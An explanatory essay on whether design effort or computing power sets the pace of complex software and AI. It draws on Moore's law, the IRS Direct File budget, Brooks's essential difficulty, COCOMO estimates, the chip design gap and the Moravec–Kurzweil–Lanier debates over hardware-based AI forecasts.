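# Design effort versus computing power as the limit on complex software and AI

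## What does it mean to say that design, not computing power, sets the pace?

A complex information system, such as an airline's booking program, a tax website or an AI model, needs computers to run it and skilled people to work out what it should do. Since the 1960s computers have become exponentially cheaper, but the cost of the skilled work has not fallen nearly as fast. Engineers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether computing power or design work holds such projects back. The answer matters for predictions about AI, because many forecasters estimate dates by extrapolating from hardware prices.

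### Compute, design effort and data structuring

*Compute* is the processing power and memory available to run, train or experiment on a system. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A phone uses compute to sharpen a photograph, and a faster chip produces the sharpened picture sooner.

Compute has long been getting cheaper, mainly because of the trend known as Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components at which a chip was cheapest per component had roughly doubled each year. That number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the manufacturing cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level, and 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years,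 and the industry stayed near that pace for decades. For the chips that now run AI, the research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses the peak speeds in the makers' specifications, so the gain on a real job can be quite different.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown mostly because developers are spending more money, and less because chips have become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

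*Design effort* is the skilled work of deciding what a system's parts do, writing them, fitting them together and testing them. Suppose a café owner wants a program that draws up the staff rota. However fast the computer is, somebody has to decide what happens when two people ask for the same Saturday off, and whether a new employee may open the café alone.

*Data structuring* is the work of putting information into a form that a system can use, such as rules, database fields, labels, or tasks with automatic grading. For example, when someone enters receipts into a spreadsheet, the typing is easier than choosing the columns and deciding whether lunch with a client on a train belongs under travel or meals.

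### Costs per kind and costs per unit

A maker pays for design once for each kind of product, but pays for materials and energy with every unit. *Unbounding the Future* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) makes this distinction in discussing molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for assembling goods molecule by molecule. It counts design, licensing and regulatory approval as costs per kind, and labour, energy, raw materials and equipment as costs per unit. If *F* is the cost per kind, *c* the cost per unit and *n* the number of units, the average cost of a unit is *F*/*n* + *c*. If a program costs 50 million dollars to design, the design cost per buyer is 50 dollars with a million buyers and 50,000 dollars with a thousand.

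Drexler and colleagues expected *c* to become very small, so that manufactured goods might be as cheap as potatoes. They made no such forecast for *F*, writing that the costs of design depend on human tastes and are "beyond predicting".

For software, *c* is close to zero. The economist Varian, in his survey *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* from around 2001, treated a fixed cost with almost free copies as normal for information goods. Computer chips are similar, since a factory costs several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars. Moore had already applied this reasoning to engineering in 1965. In a section of his paper headed "Day of Reckoning", he asked when it would make sense to build such dense circuits. His answer was to spread the engineering over many identical items, or to find ways of designing large circuits, perhaps automatically, without special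 work for each.

The two kinds of cost are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Varian cites a study of business-management software in which installing a system cost eleven times as much as buying it, because of consultants, retraining and equipment upgrades. Much of that is design effort and data structuring, which each customer has to pay for again even if the program itself costs nothing to copy.

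### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

If a system costs 50 million dollars to design and 1 million dollars in machines, making the machines a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by about 2 per cent, from 51 million to 50.01 million. Even free machines would save only 1 million dollars, whereas a 10 per cent cut in the cost of design would save 5 million.

The result depends heavily on how many copies people run. Suppose a thousand customers each run the same program on a million dollars' worth of machines. With 50 million dollars for design, the total is 1,050 million. Machines a hundred times cheaper cut it to 60 million, a fall of 94 per cent. Compute can therefore be most of the cost of using a system at scale, even when design is most of the cost of the first working copy.

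The budget of Direct File, a website where some Americans could file a federal tax return for free, is a real example of the first situation. The US tax agency, the IRS, ran it as a pilot in twelve states in early 2024 and reported spending 13.0 million dollars on developing and operating it, excluding an earlier feasibility study. Cloud services cost 0.5 million and equipment 0.2 million. Nearly all the rest went on staff, contractors and services from other federal agencies. If cloud services and equipment had been a hundred times cheaper, the IRS would have saved about 5 per cent. An audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), found about 8.8 million dollars missing from the reported figures, including an estimated 7.3 million for 29 technologists on loan from another office. Adding the missing costs reduces the share spent on cloud services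 and equipment to roughly 3 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the pilot relied on tax-processing systems that the IRS already had and did not charge to it.

More machines would not have made Direct File much better, either. The IRS reported that traffic never came near the system's capacity. Much of the work went into checking that the program applied tax law correctly, using more than 90 complete sample returns and over 1,600 further test cases. The tests still missed four errors in rare situations. The most common nuisance involved data. Users had to enter a figure from last year's return to prove their identity, and at first the IRS rejected 18.2 per cent of submissions because that figure, or a PIN that could replace it, was wrong. Clearer wording brought the rate down to 16.4 per cent. A small team then spent two weeks connecting the site to records the agency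 already held, and the rate fell to 12.1 per cent.

A harder data problem remained. Direct File passed completed tax forms on to state tax websites, and a form records only what a person claimed, such as eligibility for a credit. It leaves out the answers that led there. Where a state's rules differed slightly from the federal ones, its website might have to ask the same questions again. The IRS considered sending the answers themselves, which would have meant agreeing on a new format with the states and explaining to taxpayers what they were sharing. (The government has since cancelled the service. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that it cost 16.2 million dollars in fiscal 2025 against a projection of 61.2 million, and that the IRS had overestimated how many people would use it.)

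A *bottleneck* is an input so scarce that adding more of the others hardly raises output. An input isn't a bottleneck just because it accounts for a large share of spending. A company might spend most of its money on engineers and still get a much better product from a bigger computer. The 51-million-dollar example also holds the design fixed, but cheap computers change what people choose to build. Programmers can use a crude method that is quick to write and slow to run. They can have a computer try thousands of settings instead of having an engineer work out a single good one. Or they may attempt something more ambitious and spend more on design than before.

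The chip industry's history shows both the bottleneck and a way around it. ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the forecast that the world's chipmakers drew up together, called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress. One-off manufacturing costs for a new chip were just reaching a million dollars, while design routinely cost tens of millions, much the same ratio as in the example above. The number of transistors available was growing faster than engineers' ability to use them meaningfully. Ten years later, ITRS's *Design* (2011) repeated the warning in almost the same words. Yet it also estimated that the hardware design of a typical chip for portable devices cost 25.7 million dollars, and would have cost about 7.7 billion, 300 times as much, if design tools had not improved since 1993. This estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a model, and from a working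 group whose subject was design tools. But if it is even roughly right, design effort per transistor fell enormously because engineers handed much of the work to software, which runs on cheap compute.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that design sets the pace can mean quite different things, and evidence that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

The **strong version** holds that more compute achieves nothing without more design. Supporting it would require showing that results do not improve when a team gets a much larger machine but keeps the same methods. This seems roughly true of Direct File. But a single field where the same method does better with more compute would refute the general claim, and AI appears to be such a field. Epoch AI concludes that training AI systems with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. That conclusion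 combines compute with data, and researchers also improved their methods over the same years, so compute may deserve less credit for the gains, but it still deserves some.

According to the **moderate version**, progress needs both inputs and design grows more slowly, so design is usually the scarcer one. Evidence for this would include idle machines, or gains from extra compute that shrink until somebody finds a better method. The transistors that chip designers could not put to good use fit this pattern. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post by a researcher who studies the future of technology, also fits it. Sandberg found that better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often seemed to bring larger jumps. Evidence against the moderate version would include finished designs waiting for machines,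 or design work that had begun to speed up as fast as compute. The argument also depends on how easily one input can stand in for the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

In the **weak version**, design delays progress without capping it, so a capability does arrive, but some years after the hardware for it becomes affordable. A record of late successes would support this view. It would count against the view if capabilities appeared as soon as the hardware was affordable, or if compute and engineering effort both grew for a long time and nothing improved. The weak version is too easy to defend, because any failure so far can be explained as a delay. It becomes testable only when its supporters specify how long the delay should be.

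### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the reasoning that several well-known AI forecasts share:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within a few decades processing power greater than that of the human brain will be inexpensive.
2. Once such power is inexpensive, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two decades.
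3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The hardware trend supports only the first step. A working system needs both an affordable machine and a finished design, so it arrives only when the later of the two is ready. Predicting that date from a hardware chart assumes that the design will be ready when the machine is, or within some fixed time afterwards, but the chart doesn't show how long that time is. Sandberg's post about a talk the two gave on the same argument allows 30 years for the second step, while the abstract allows two decades. Critics usually dispute the second step, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier did in 2000 against forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil.

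If the strong version of the claim is true, the hardware trend is almost useless for forecasting the date. If the moderate version is true, the trend is somewhat useful, but a forecaster also needs to estimate how fast design is improving. If the weak version is true, the forecast date becomes later by the length of the delay.

Hiring more people may not shorten the delay much. Sandberg argued that some of the work has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment to plan the next, and because important ideas are rare. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten. By his figures, hardware capacity grew a billionfold between 1970 and 2010 and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve as radically.

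Even if design is slow, human-level AI could bring sudden change, because hardware keeps improving while the designers work. Sandberg calls the result a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than the first human-level system needs. At the rate Epoch AI measures for recent chips, a dollar would buy more than fifty times as much computing power after ten years. The first successful system could then run in dozens of copies for what one would have cost ten years earlier, and those copies could work on improving AI. Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to come late but then change things abruptly, while optimists should expect an earlier and smoother change.

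That argument assumes that the missing design arrives more or less all at once, after spare computing power has built up for years. If progress instead comes in many steps, each using all the compute that developers can afford, little spare compute builds up. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute looks more like this stepwise pattern.

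## Why did large programs stay expensive while computers became cheap?

In the 1950s computers were slow and short of memory, and programmers spent much of their time squeezing calculations into them. Programming became harder as machines grew more than a thousand times as powerful, though many people had expected better machines to solve the problem. In *The Humble Programmer*, a 1972 lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra said that with gigantic computers, programming had become "an equally gigantic problem." He explained that ambitions had grown in proportion to the hardware. Customers wanted systems that nobody would have attempted a few years earlier, and programmers had to write them.

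### The software crisis

Large programs arrived late, cost far more than planned and contained serious errors, a problem people in the industry called the software crisis. According to Dijkstra, engineers first admitted it openly at a conference in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. Putnam wrote in *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control* that cost overruns of 200 to 300 per cent and delays of up to 100 per cent had been almost universal for 25 years. His company sold a method of estimating software costs, so he had some reason to emphasize how bad the problem was.

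In *Computer Software* (1968), Armerding put the cost of software close to that of hardware, or perhaps above it. In 1972 Dijkstra thought the two costs were of the same order, and hardware manufacturers were promising a tenfold fall in prices over the next decade. If a system's hardware and software each cost 1 million dollars, and the hardware then falls to 100,000 dollars, software's share of the total rises from 50 to 91 per cent, even though programming costs the same as before.

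Dijkstra argued that society would not accept such an imbalance, so programmers would have to become about ten times as effective. He predicted that before the end of the 1970s, teams would build the hardest systems of the day with a few per cent of the labour and almost no bugs. That didn't happen, and in the mid-1980s software engineers were still looking for a tenfold improvement.

### Boehm's cost ratio and its critics

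The best-known number from this period comes from a curve that Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published in 1973. It showed software growing from a small part of the cost of a computer system in 1955 to a predicted 90 per cent by 1985. *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023), a post on Shape of Code, a blog about evidence in software engineering, traced the data behind the curve. Boehm had given three examples in a 1972 report: the US Air Force expected to spend three times as much on software as on hardware, one military command system had 50 to 100 million dollars of hardware and 722 million of software, and NASA had recently spent 100 million on hardware and 200 million on software.

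Harvey Cragon called the ratio a myth in 1982. He cited several large groups of computer users whose split between hardware and software spending had barely changed since the early 1970s. He suggested that Boehm's figures described projects in which a customer pays for a new program and installs it once. Under the average-cost formula *F*/*n* + *c*, software's share of the total falls as more sites use the same program. If the command system's hardware cost 75 million dollars, software made up 91 per cent of the total, but it would have made up 9 per cent if a hundred sites had bought the same hardware and run the same program.

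Werner Frank, who had published a similar forecast in 1968, went further in 1983 and called the ratio "Myth No. 1". He reproduced 15 charts from articles that treated the prediction as fact, and accepted some of the blame. Boehm replied to Cragon that they agreed on the main points, and they probably did. The curve described one-off military systems reasonably well but computing in general poorly.

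### Essential and accidental difficulty

The most influential explanation of why programming itself failed to get cheaper came from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in working out the data, rules and functions that make up a program and how they fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing that design in a programming language and making it run within the limits of a machine. For the café's rota program, deciding who gets Saturday off is essential work, while fitting the rota into a computer with too little memory is accidental.

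Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. If accidental work takes up a share *s* of all effort, eliminating it makes programmers 1/(1 − *s*) times as productive. With *s* at one half, productivity doubles. A tenfold gain requires *s* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed too much accidental work for the share to be that high. High-level languages, which let programmers write something closer to ordinary formulas and sentences than to machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most observers' estimates. A fivefold gain means they had removed four fifths of the old effort, which later inventions could not remove again.

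Faster computers were also of limited help to programmers. Brooks reckoned that thinking would still be the main activity in a programmer's day even if machines were ten times faster.

Several features of software make the essential part stubborn:

- Programmers merge similar pieces of code into one, so a larger program has more *different* parts, and these interact.
- Much of the complexity is arbitrary, because a program has to fit rules and systems that other people designed. Direct File had to match federal tax law, the tax agency's identity checks and the websites of individual states.
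- Users find new uses for a successful program and ask for changes, and the program usually outlives the machine it was written for.
- There is no equivalent of a floor plan on which a client and a designer can both see the mistake.

Brooks considered deciding exactly what to build the hardest part of building software. Clients usually don't know in enough detail what they want, and he doubted that they could know before trying an early version.

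The weak point in the argument is *s*, which Brooks did not measure. He wrote that he believed conceptual work now took most of the time. A 1956 analysis of very large programs, quoted in Boehm's survey of the field, supports him. In that analysis, writing the code took 10 per cent of the effort, specifications took 40 per cent and testing took 50 per cent. Perfect coding tools would have saved the 10 per cent, plus the part of testing spent finding coding mistakes. By the same reasoning, the gain from AI agents that write code depends on how much of the specifying and testing they can also take over.

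The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only single developments, and Brooks expected many smaller improvements, pursued steadily, to add up to a factor of ten. He also thought that hardware, rather than software, was the anomaly. Hardware's performance for the price had improved a millionfold in 30 years, while software was progressing at about the speed of other technologies.

### Why more people help so little

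Brooks had already argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that hiring more designers would not solve a shortage of design effort. His rule, now known as Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need teaching, and the people who can teach them are already behind schedule. Everyone also has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225. If each person spends half an hour a week coordinating with each colleague, a member of the small team spends two hours a week on coordination and a member of the large one spends more than 24.

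Real teams avoid the worst of this by dividing the work so that most pairs of people never need to talk. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of the effect remains in 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The teams had between 2 and 1,711 people, and output per person was measured in several ways, such as lines changed. With the pattern of collaboration held constant, doubling the team cut average output per member by 22 to 30 per cent, so total output rose by about 40 to 56 per cent. If that rate holds over several doublings, a team ten times as large produces about three to four times as much.

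This supports a milder claim than Brooks's law. Extra people add less and less, but on average they still add something. The study also compares teams of different sizes, most of them with volunteers who come and go, and doesn't follow a late project on which a manager suddenly doubles the staff. However, output was much lower where developers spent more of their time editing other people's code, which fits Brooks's explanation well.

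*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued the opposite, that output in open-source projects grows faster than the number of contributors. It used a random sample of 164 projects, whereas the study it disputed covered popular projects with more than 50 active developers. The results may be compatible if adding people raises output per person in very small teams and lowers it in large ones. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Murić and colleagues found faster-than-proportional growth among projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but the effect began to fade above ten. Gote and colleagues think that flawed data explain much of the disagreement, since at least 96 per cent of GitHub's repositories are unsuitable for studying teamwork. The tool used to extract the data can also change the conclusion, as it did in one of three studies of software projects that Hoess, Paradis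 and colleagues repeated with four tools each in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025).

### Estimating effort from the size of a program

Boehm tried to turn experience of this kind into a formula. Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics*, describes the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which he fitted to 63 completed projects. In its basic form:

effort = *a* × (thousands of lines of code)^*b*

Effort is in person-months, and *a* and *b* depend on the kind of project. For ambitious programs with tight constraints, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.2. A 1,000-line program then takes 3.6 person-months. A 100,000-line program takes 3.6 × 100^1.2, or about 904 person-months, which is 251 times the effort for 100 times the code. A companion formula gives calendar time as 2.5 × effort^0.32 months, so the small program takes one person nearly four months, and the large one takes about 41 people 22 months.

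How fast effort grows with program size depends on the exponent *b*. For small teams on familiar ground Boehm used 1.05, so 100 times the code takes 126 times the effort. His survey lists rival models with exponents from 0.91 to 1.2. At 0.91, large programs take less effort per line, and 100 times the code takes only 66 times the effort. The data of the time therefore did not settle whether large programs cost disproportionately more, although by Boehm's own figures they did.

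A more detailed version of COCOMO multiplies the result by factors for 15 features of the project, and some of these show how far compute could replace design effort. If a program has to use nearly all of a machine's speed, the estimate rises by 66 per cent. Needing nearly all of the memory raises it by 56 per cent, and both together multiply it by 2.6. A machine with speed and memory to spare removes these penalties, and giving programmers a computer that responds at once, instead of after some hours, cuts effort by a further 13 per cent. Ten times more computing power beyond that would not reduce the estimate.

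The detailed version of Boehm's COCOMO model came within 20 per cent of the true effort about 68 per cent of the time on the 63 projects he had used to build it. But when Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, applied COCOMO and three other models to 15 business projects from a consulting firm, their average errors ranged from 85 to 772 per cent. After Kemerer adjusted the models to the firm's own history, the best of them explained 88 per cent of the variation in effort. Program size is therefore a good guide to effort only when the model has been fitted to the organisation using it.

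Even that result overstates the accuracy of the two models that rely on lines of code, including COCOMO, because Kemerer counted the lines after the programs were finished, while a manager has to guess the number beforehand. In one experiment that Boehm reports, seven teams wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs ranged from 1,514 to 4,606 lines. He judged that estimates made at the very start of a project could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, because nobody had yet decided what the program should do.

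Thirty years of newer methods for estimating software effort brought little improvement. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016) compared a range of them on the COCOMO data and found none that beat Boehm's original procedure. How people collected the data mattered more than which method they used.

### The same gap in chip design

Chip designers have more transistors available than they can use, and this gap looks easier to measure because the industry counts transistors. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, warned of the gap in 1997. Engineers often quote growth of 58 per cent a year in the number of transistors on a chip, against 21 per cent in the number that one designer could handle. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 97 and the second to 6.7. At those rates, a company would need more than 14 times as many designers at the end of the decade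 as at the start to fill the largest possible chip.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the figures used. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) gives SEMATECH's rates as about 40 and 20 per cent. Over ten years these compound to factors of 29 and 6.2, so the company would need fewer than five times as many designers. Foster concluded that the industry never experienced even this smaller gap.

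Chipmakers avoided this problem mainly because a chip takes far less design work than its transistor count suggests. Much of a modern chip is memory, which repeats one small circuit millions of times. A common kind of fast memory uses six transistors for each bit, so a megabyte contains about 50 million transistors, nearly all of them in copies of the same six-transistor circuit. Brooks had pointed out that software lacks this repetition, because a programmer who needs the same thing twice writes it once.

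Companies also reused whole circuit blocks. A firm that needs a processor or memory controller can license a finished one and connect it to its own circuits. SemiWiki, a trade site, notes that the roadmap's experts were already counting on such reuse to narrow the gap.

Automation also made chips much cheaper to design. Designers stopped drawing individual circuits and began describing in text what a chip should do. Programs now choose the components, place them and route the wires between them, trying enormous numbers of arrangements. According to ITRS, a typical chip in 2001 was about 23 times cheaper to design than it would have been with the tools and methods of 1993.

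The roadmap's cost estimates may be based on little data. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a report from a conference on design tools, describes growing dissatisfaction with the roadmap's well-known cost chart. Several engineers said the chart relied on one company's figures for a single design.

The gap did not vanish completely, either. From about 2007, transistor density in actual products rose about 1.6-fold with each manufacturing generation, although the process allowed it to double. Designers left part of the available capacity unused, as expected under the moderate version of the claim, but they still had far more capacity to work with in each generation.

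### What languages, libraries and reuse achieved

Programmers also found ways to save effort, starting with high-level languages. Later they built libraries, which are collections of finished code that a program can call on, and open-source software, which anyone may use and alter for free. All of these clearly raised productivity, but it is hard to say by how much.

The usual measure of programming productivity, lines of code per month, can fall when productivity rises. Suppose a program takes 10,000 lines and ten months in a low-level language, or 2,000 lines and four months in a high-level one. The programmer's output falls from 1,000 lines a month to 500, but the customer gets the same program in less than half the time. Programmers who improve a program by shortening it also score worse. Gote and colleagues dealt with this by counting deletions and simplifications as output too. The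 measures they compared mostly agreed when averaged over whole teams, but they all measure how much code changed, not whether the change was worth making. Any growth rate for software productivity, including the one the forecaster Ray Kurzweil later used, has the same problem.

The better early measurements are mixed. Boehm cites a study of 278 business programs in which modern programming practices made little difference to lines written per hour. He suspected the programs were too repetitive to show much benefit. He also cites experiments in which teams using prototypes or very high-level languages finished with significantly less effort. Brooks's factor of five for high-level languages summarizes informed opinion rather than experimental results.

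Reuse probably reduced effort more than any improvement in writing code, because it removes essential work as well as accidental work. Somebody else has already decided what the component does and tested it. In the COCOMO example, if a library supplies 90,000 of the 100,000 lines, the team writes 10,000, and the estimate falls from 904 person-months to 57. The actual reduction is smaller, because the team has to choose the library, learn it and work around whatever doesn't fit. Reuse became common enough to make the formula less reliable. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced COCOMO 2.0, lists software assembled largely from bought components among the kinds that were increasingly hard to estimate with the old version.

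Brooks regarded the mass market for software, which spreads the cost of design over many customers, as the most important long-run trend in the field. Cheap hardware created this market. In 1960, a company that had paid 2 million dollars for a computer could justify another 250,000 for a payroll program written to fit its own procedures. By the mid-1980s an office computer cost 50,000 dollars, and a custom program at the old price would have cost five times as much as the machine. Companies therefore bought standard packages and changed their payroll procedures to fit. Brooks noted that in the 1950s and 1960s study after study had found customers unwilling to adapt this way, and that the packages had hardly changed since.

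Customers can share the cost of a program only when many of them need nearly the same one. The first system of its kind has no other customers to share the cost, and its builders cannot buy its new parts ready-made.

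## How did the cost of software become an argument against hardware-based forecasts?

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the price of computing to predict when machines would match people. Each estimated how much processing the human brain does, then extended the hardware trend to the year when an ordinary buyer could afford that much. Several critics countered with the lessons programmers had learned from decades of late and faulty software.

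### Dates from the size of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do some of the same work. He estimated that a human retina checks a million points for edges and movement about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected machines that powerful to cost about 1,000 dollars in the 2020s, and home computers to reach that power before 2030.

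Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips provided the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

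Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's speed were 100 to 200 times Moravec's, if one calculation counts as one instruction. In Edge's *The Singularity* he put it at 20 million billion calculations a second and expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much computing power within about twenty years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to one of his later books, halves the figure and puts the date at around 2023. The disagreement with Moravec hardly matters to the forecasts, because when prices halve every year, a 200-fold difference delays the date by less than eight years.

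Kurzweil and Moravec treated software differently. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil expected the hardware by 2020 but the software only around 2030, with machine intelligence dominating biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050. This delay of about ten years fits the weak version of the claim that design sets the pace. Moravec allowed for no separate software delay and blamed AI's poor record on slow machines: between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers had so little money that their programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read print and recognise speech.

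In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that this history proved much. He pointed out that Moravec's successes came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on processor speed. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster processors might not help with those.

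Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances and offered a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation has become fast enough. If their funders dismiss half of them and double the computing power of the rest, they reach it in year 19, provided that 500 people can discover in 19 years what 1,000 would have discovered in 20. If ten researchers have a supercomputer each, the hardware is fast enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

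So design effort could set the date even in Moravec's own model. Hanson asked for the missing production function, an equation that gives the rate of successful trials from the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

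Moravec's hardware dates have held up fairly well. Grace (2015) found that a billion floating-point operations a second cost about 3 dollars, close to the 1 dollar or so implied by his curve. By the conversion Grace used, 100 million MIPS is about 43 trillion operations a second, and graphics cards costing around 1,000 dollars reached that peak speed in the mid-2020s. Kurzweil's 10 million billion operations a second was still more than a hundred times the peak speed available at that price.

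Moravec was wrong about what people would pay. He thought nobody would use a 20-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when real people cost so much less, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Companies now spend far more than that on training a single model, because they can then run as many copies as they like. Moravec himself had described this arrangement, in which large computers at a factory do the training and ordinary robots receive the result. But he still based his date for human-level AI on when a 1,000-dollar machine would be powerful enough, which ignored the growth in budgets.

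### Lanier's case against relying on Moore's law

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecasts from a programmer's point of view. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote of the "Great Shame of computer science", by which he meant that people hadn't become much better at writing software as computers got much faster. For computers to design their own successors, somebody would first have to write the program that started the process, and Lanier saw no sign that anyone could.

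Lanier's main explanation was that software is brittle. A single wrong character can stop a program, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt still carries traffic. Programmers therefore hesitate to alter old code that works, and write new code to fit around it. As a system grows, more of it is old, and more effort goes into dealing with small incompatibilities between parts written for different purposes. Planning ahead would help the next programmer, but it takes time, and Lanier thought Moore's law left even less of it by pushing companies to release new versions faster. He suspected that many of these problems would arise even if something other than a human wrote the code.

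Lanier also argued that problems grow along with processors. Around 1990, a program on his laptop took about an hour to index his files so that he could search their contents. Ten years later, his laptop was much faster in every respect, but the indexing had to run overnight.

He gave two reasons for such slowdowns. First, the work in many jobs grows faster than the amount of data. If a program compares every file with every other, 100 times as many files require about 10,000 times as many comparisons, so even a processor 100 times as fast takes about 100 times as long. Second, the parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data to and from disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much and its connection is ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is.

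Lanier himself attributed the slow indexing to the mismatch between disks and connections. His most memorable example is therefore poor evidence for his main point, because it shows a hardware bottleneck and a user with many more files, not a failure to write good software.

The most original part of the essay concerns layers. An operating system changes slowly, and programs that run on it can change quickly because they can rely on it to stay the same. Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that one fast layer would be enough. They imagined a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, running on the Linux operating system and growing with Moore's law until it could rewrite Linux itself. Lanier objected that in every known case "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Programmers could write a new applet, a small program inside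 a web page, in very little time, but it would look much like all the others. (He saw the same trade-off in living things, where germs adapt to drugs quickly but would take a very long time to become owls.)

Lanier expected that if hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, looking after computers would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". This is close to the moderate version of the claim, because it allows that computing power plus new ideas might be enough.

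### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil first answered the complaint about slow computers by inviting Lanier to try doing a day's work on a machine from fifteen years earlier. He thought computers still have delays because users keep demanding more functions, and that the delays would soon disappear if users stopped. Dijkstra had said much the same in 1972. Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be fragile, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care.

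His evidence of progress came from speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training for each user, and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, handled continuous speech, and was much more accurate. Vocabulary per dollar therefore grew 10,000-fold in 16 years, doubling about every 14 months.

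That rate is a poor measure of how productive programmers had become. Customers in 2001 had much faster processors, and more of them were sharing the cost of the design. Programmers had also stopped writing much of the content by hand. Moravec describes Sphinx II, a 1992 speech program whose word detectors came from hundreds of hours of recordings. Thousands of volunteers had supplied the recordings in return for pizza and ice cream.

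Kurzweil estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors. He based this on his own experience that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed at least a year to do 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means four, the work fell from at least 144 person-months to about 14. A tenfold gain over 25 years is a doubling every seven and a half years, so six is plausible, but the estimate relies on one employer's memory of different projects.

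From 2001 to 2026, a doubling every six years multiplies software productivity by 2^(25/6), or about 18, while a doubling every year multiplies computing power by 2^25, or about 33 million. If programmers had to write enough code by hand to use all that extra capacity, a company would need almost 1.9 million times as many of them. Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil assumed. At the pace Epoch AI measures for recent AI chips, a doubling every 1.7 years, hardware would improve about 27,000-fold over 25 years, still 1,500 times the gain in software.

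Kurzweil proposed to close this gap by using spare computing power for learning, much as chip designers had used their spare transistors for memory. In his field, pattern recognition, engineers used what he called self-organising methods, such as neural networks. The engineer writes a fairly short program that sets up the learning, and the program then works out most of its own settings from examples. A system built this way can become much more complex without becoming as brittle as a long list of explicit rules.

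Moravec had already seen this happen in programs that read printed text. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programmers built detectors for the parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. Robot programs changed in a similar way as they grew from a few hundred thousand bytes to tens of millions. On this account, cheap computing did replace design effort, but only after someone invented a learning method that could use it.

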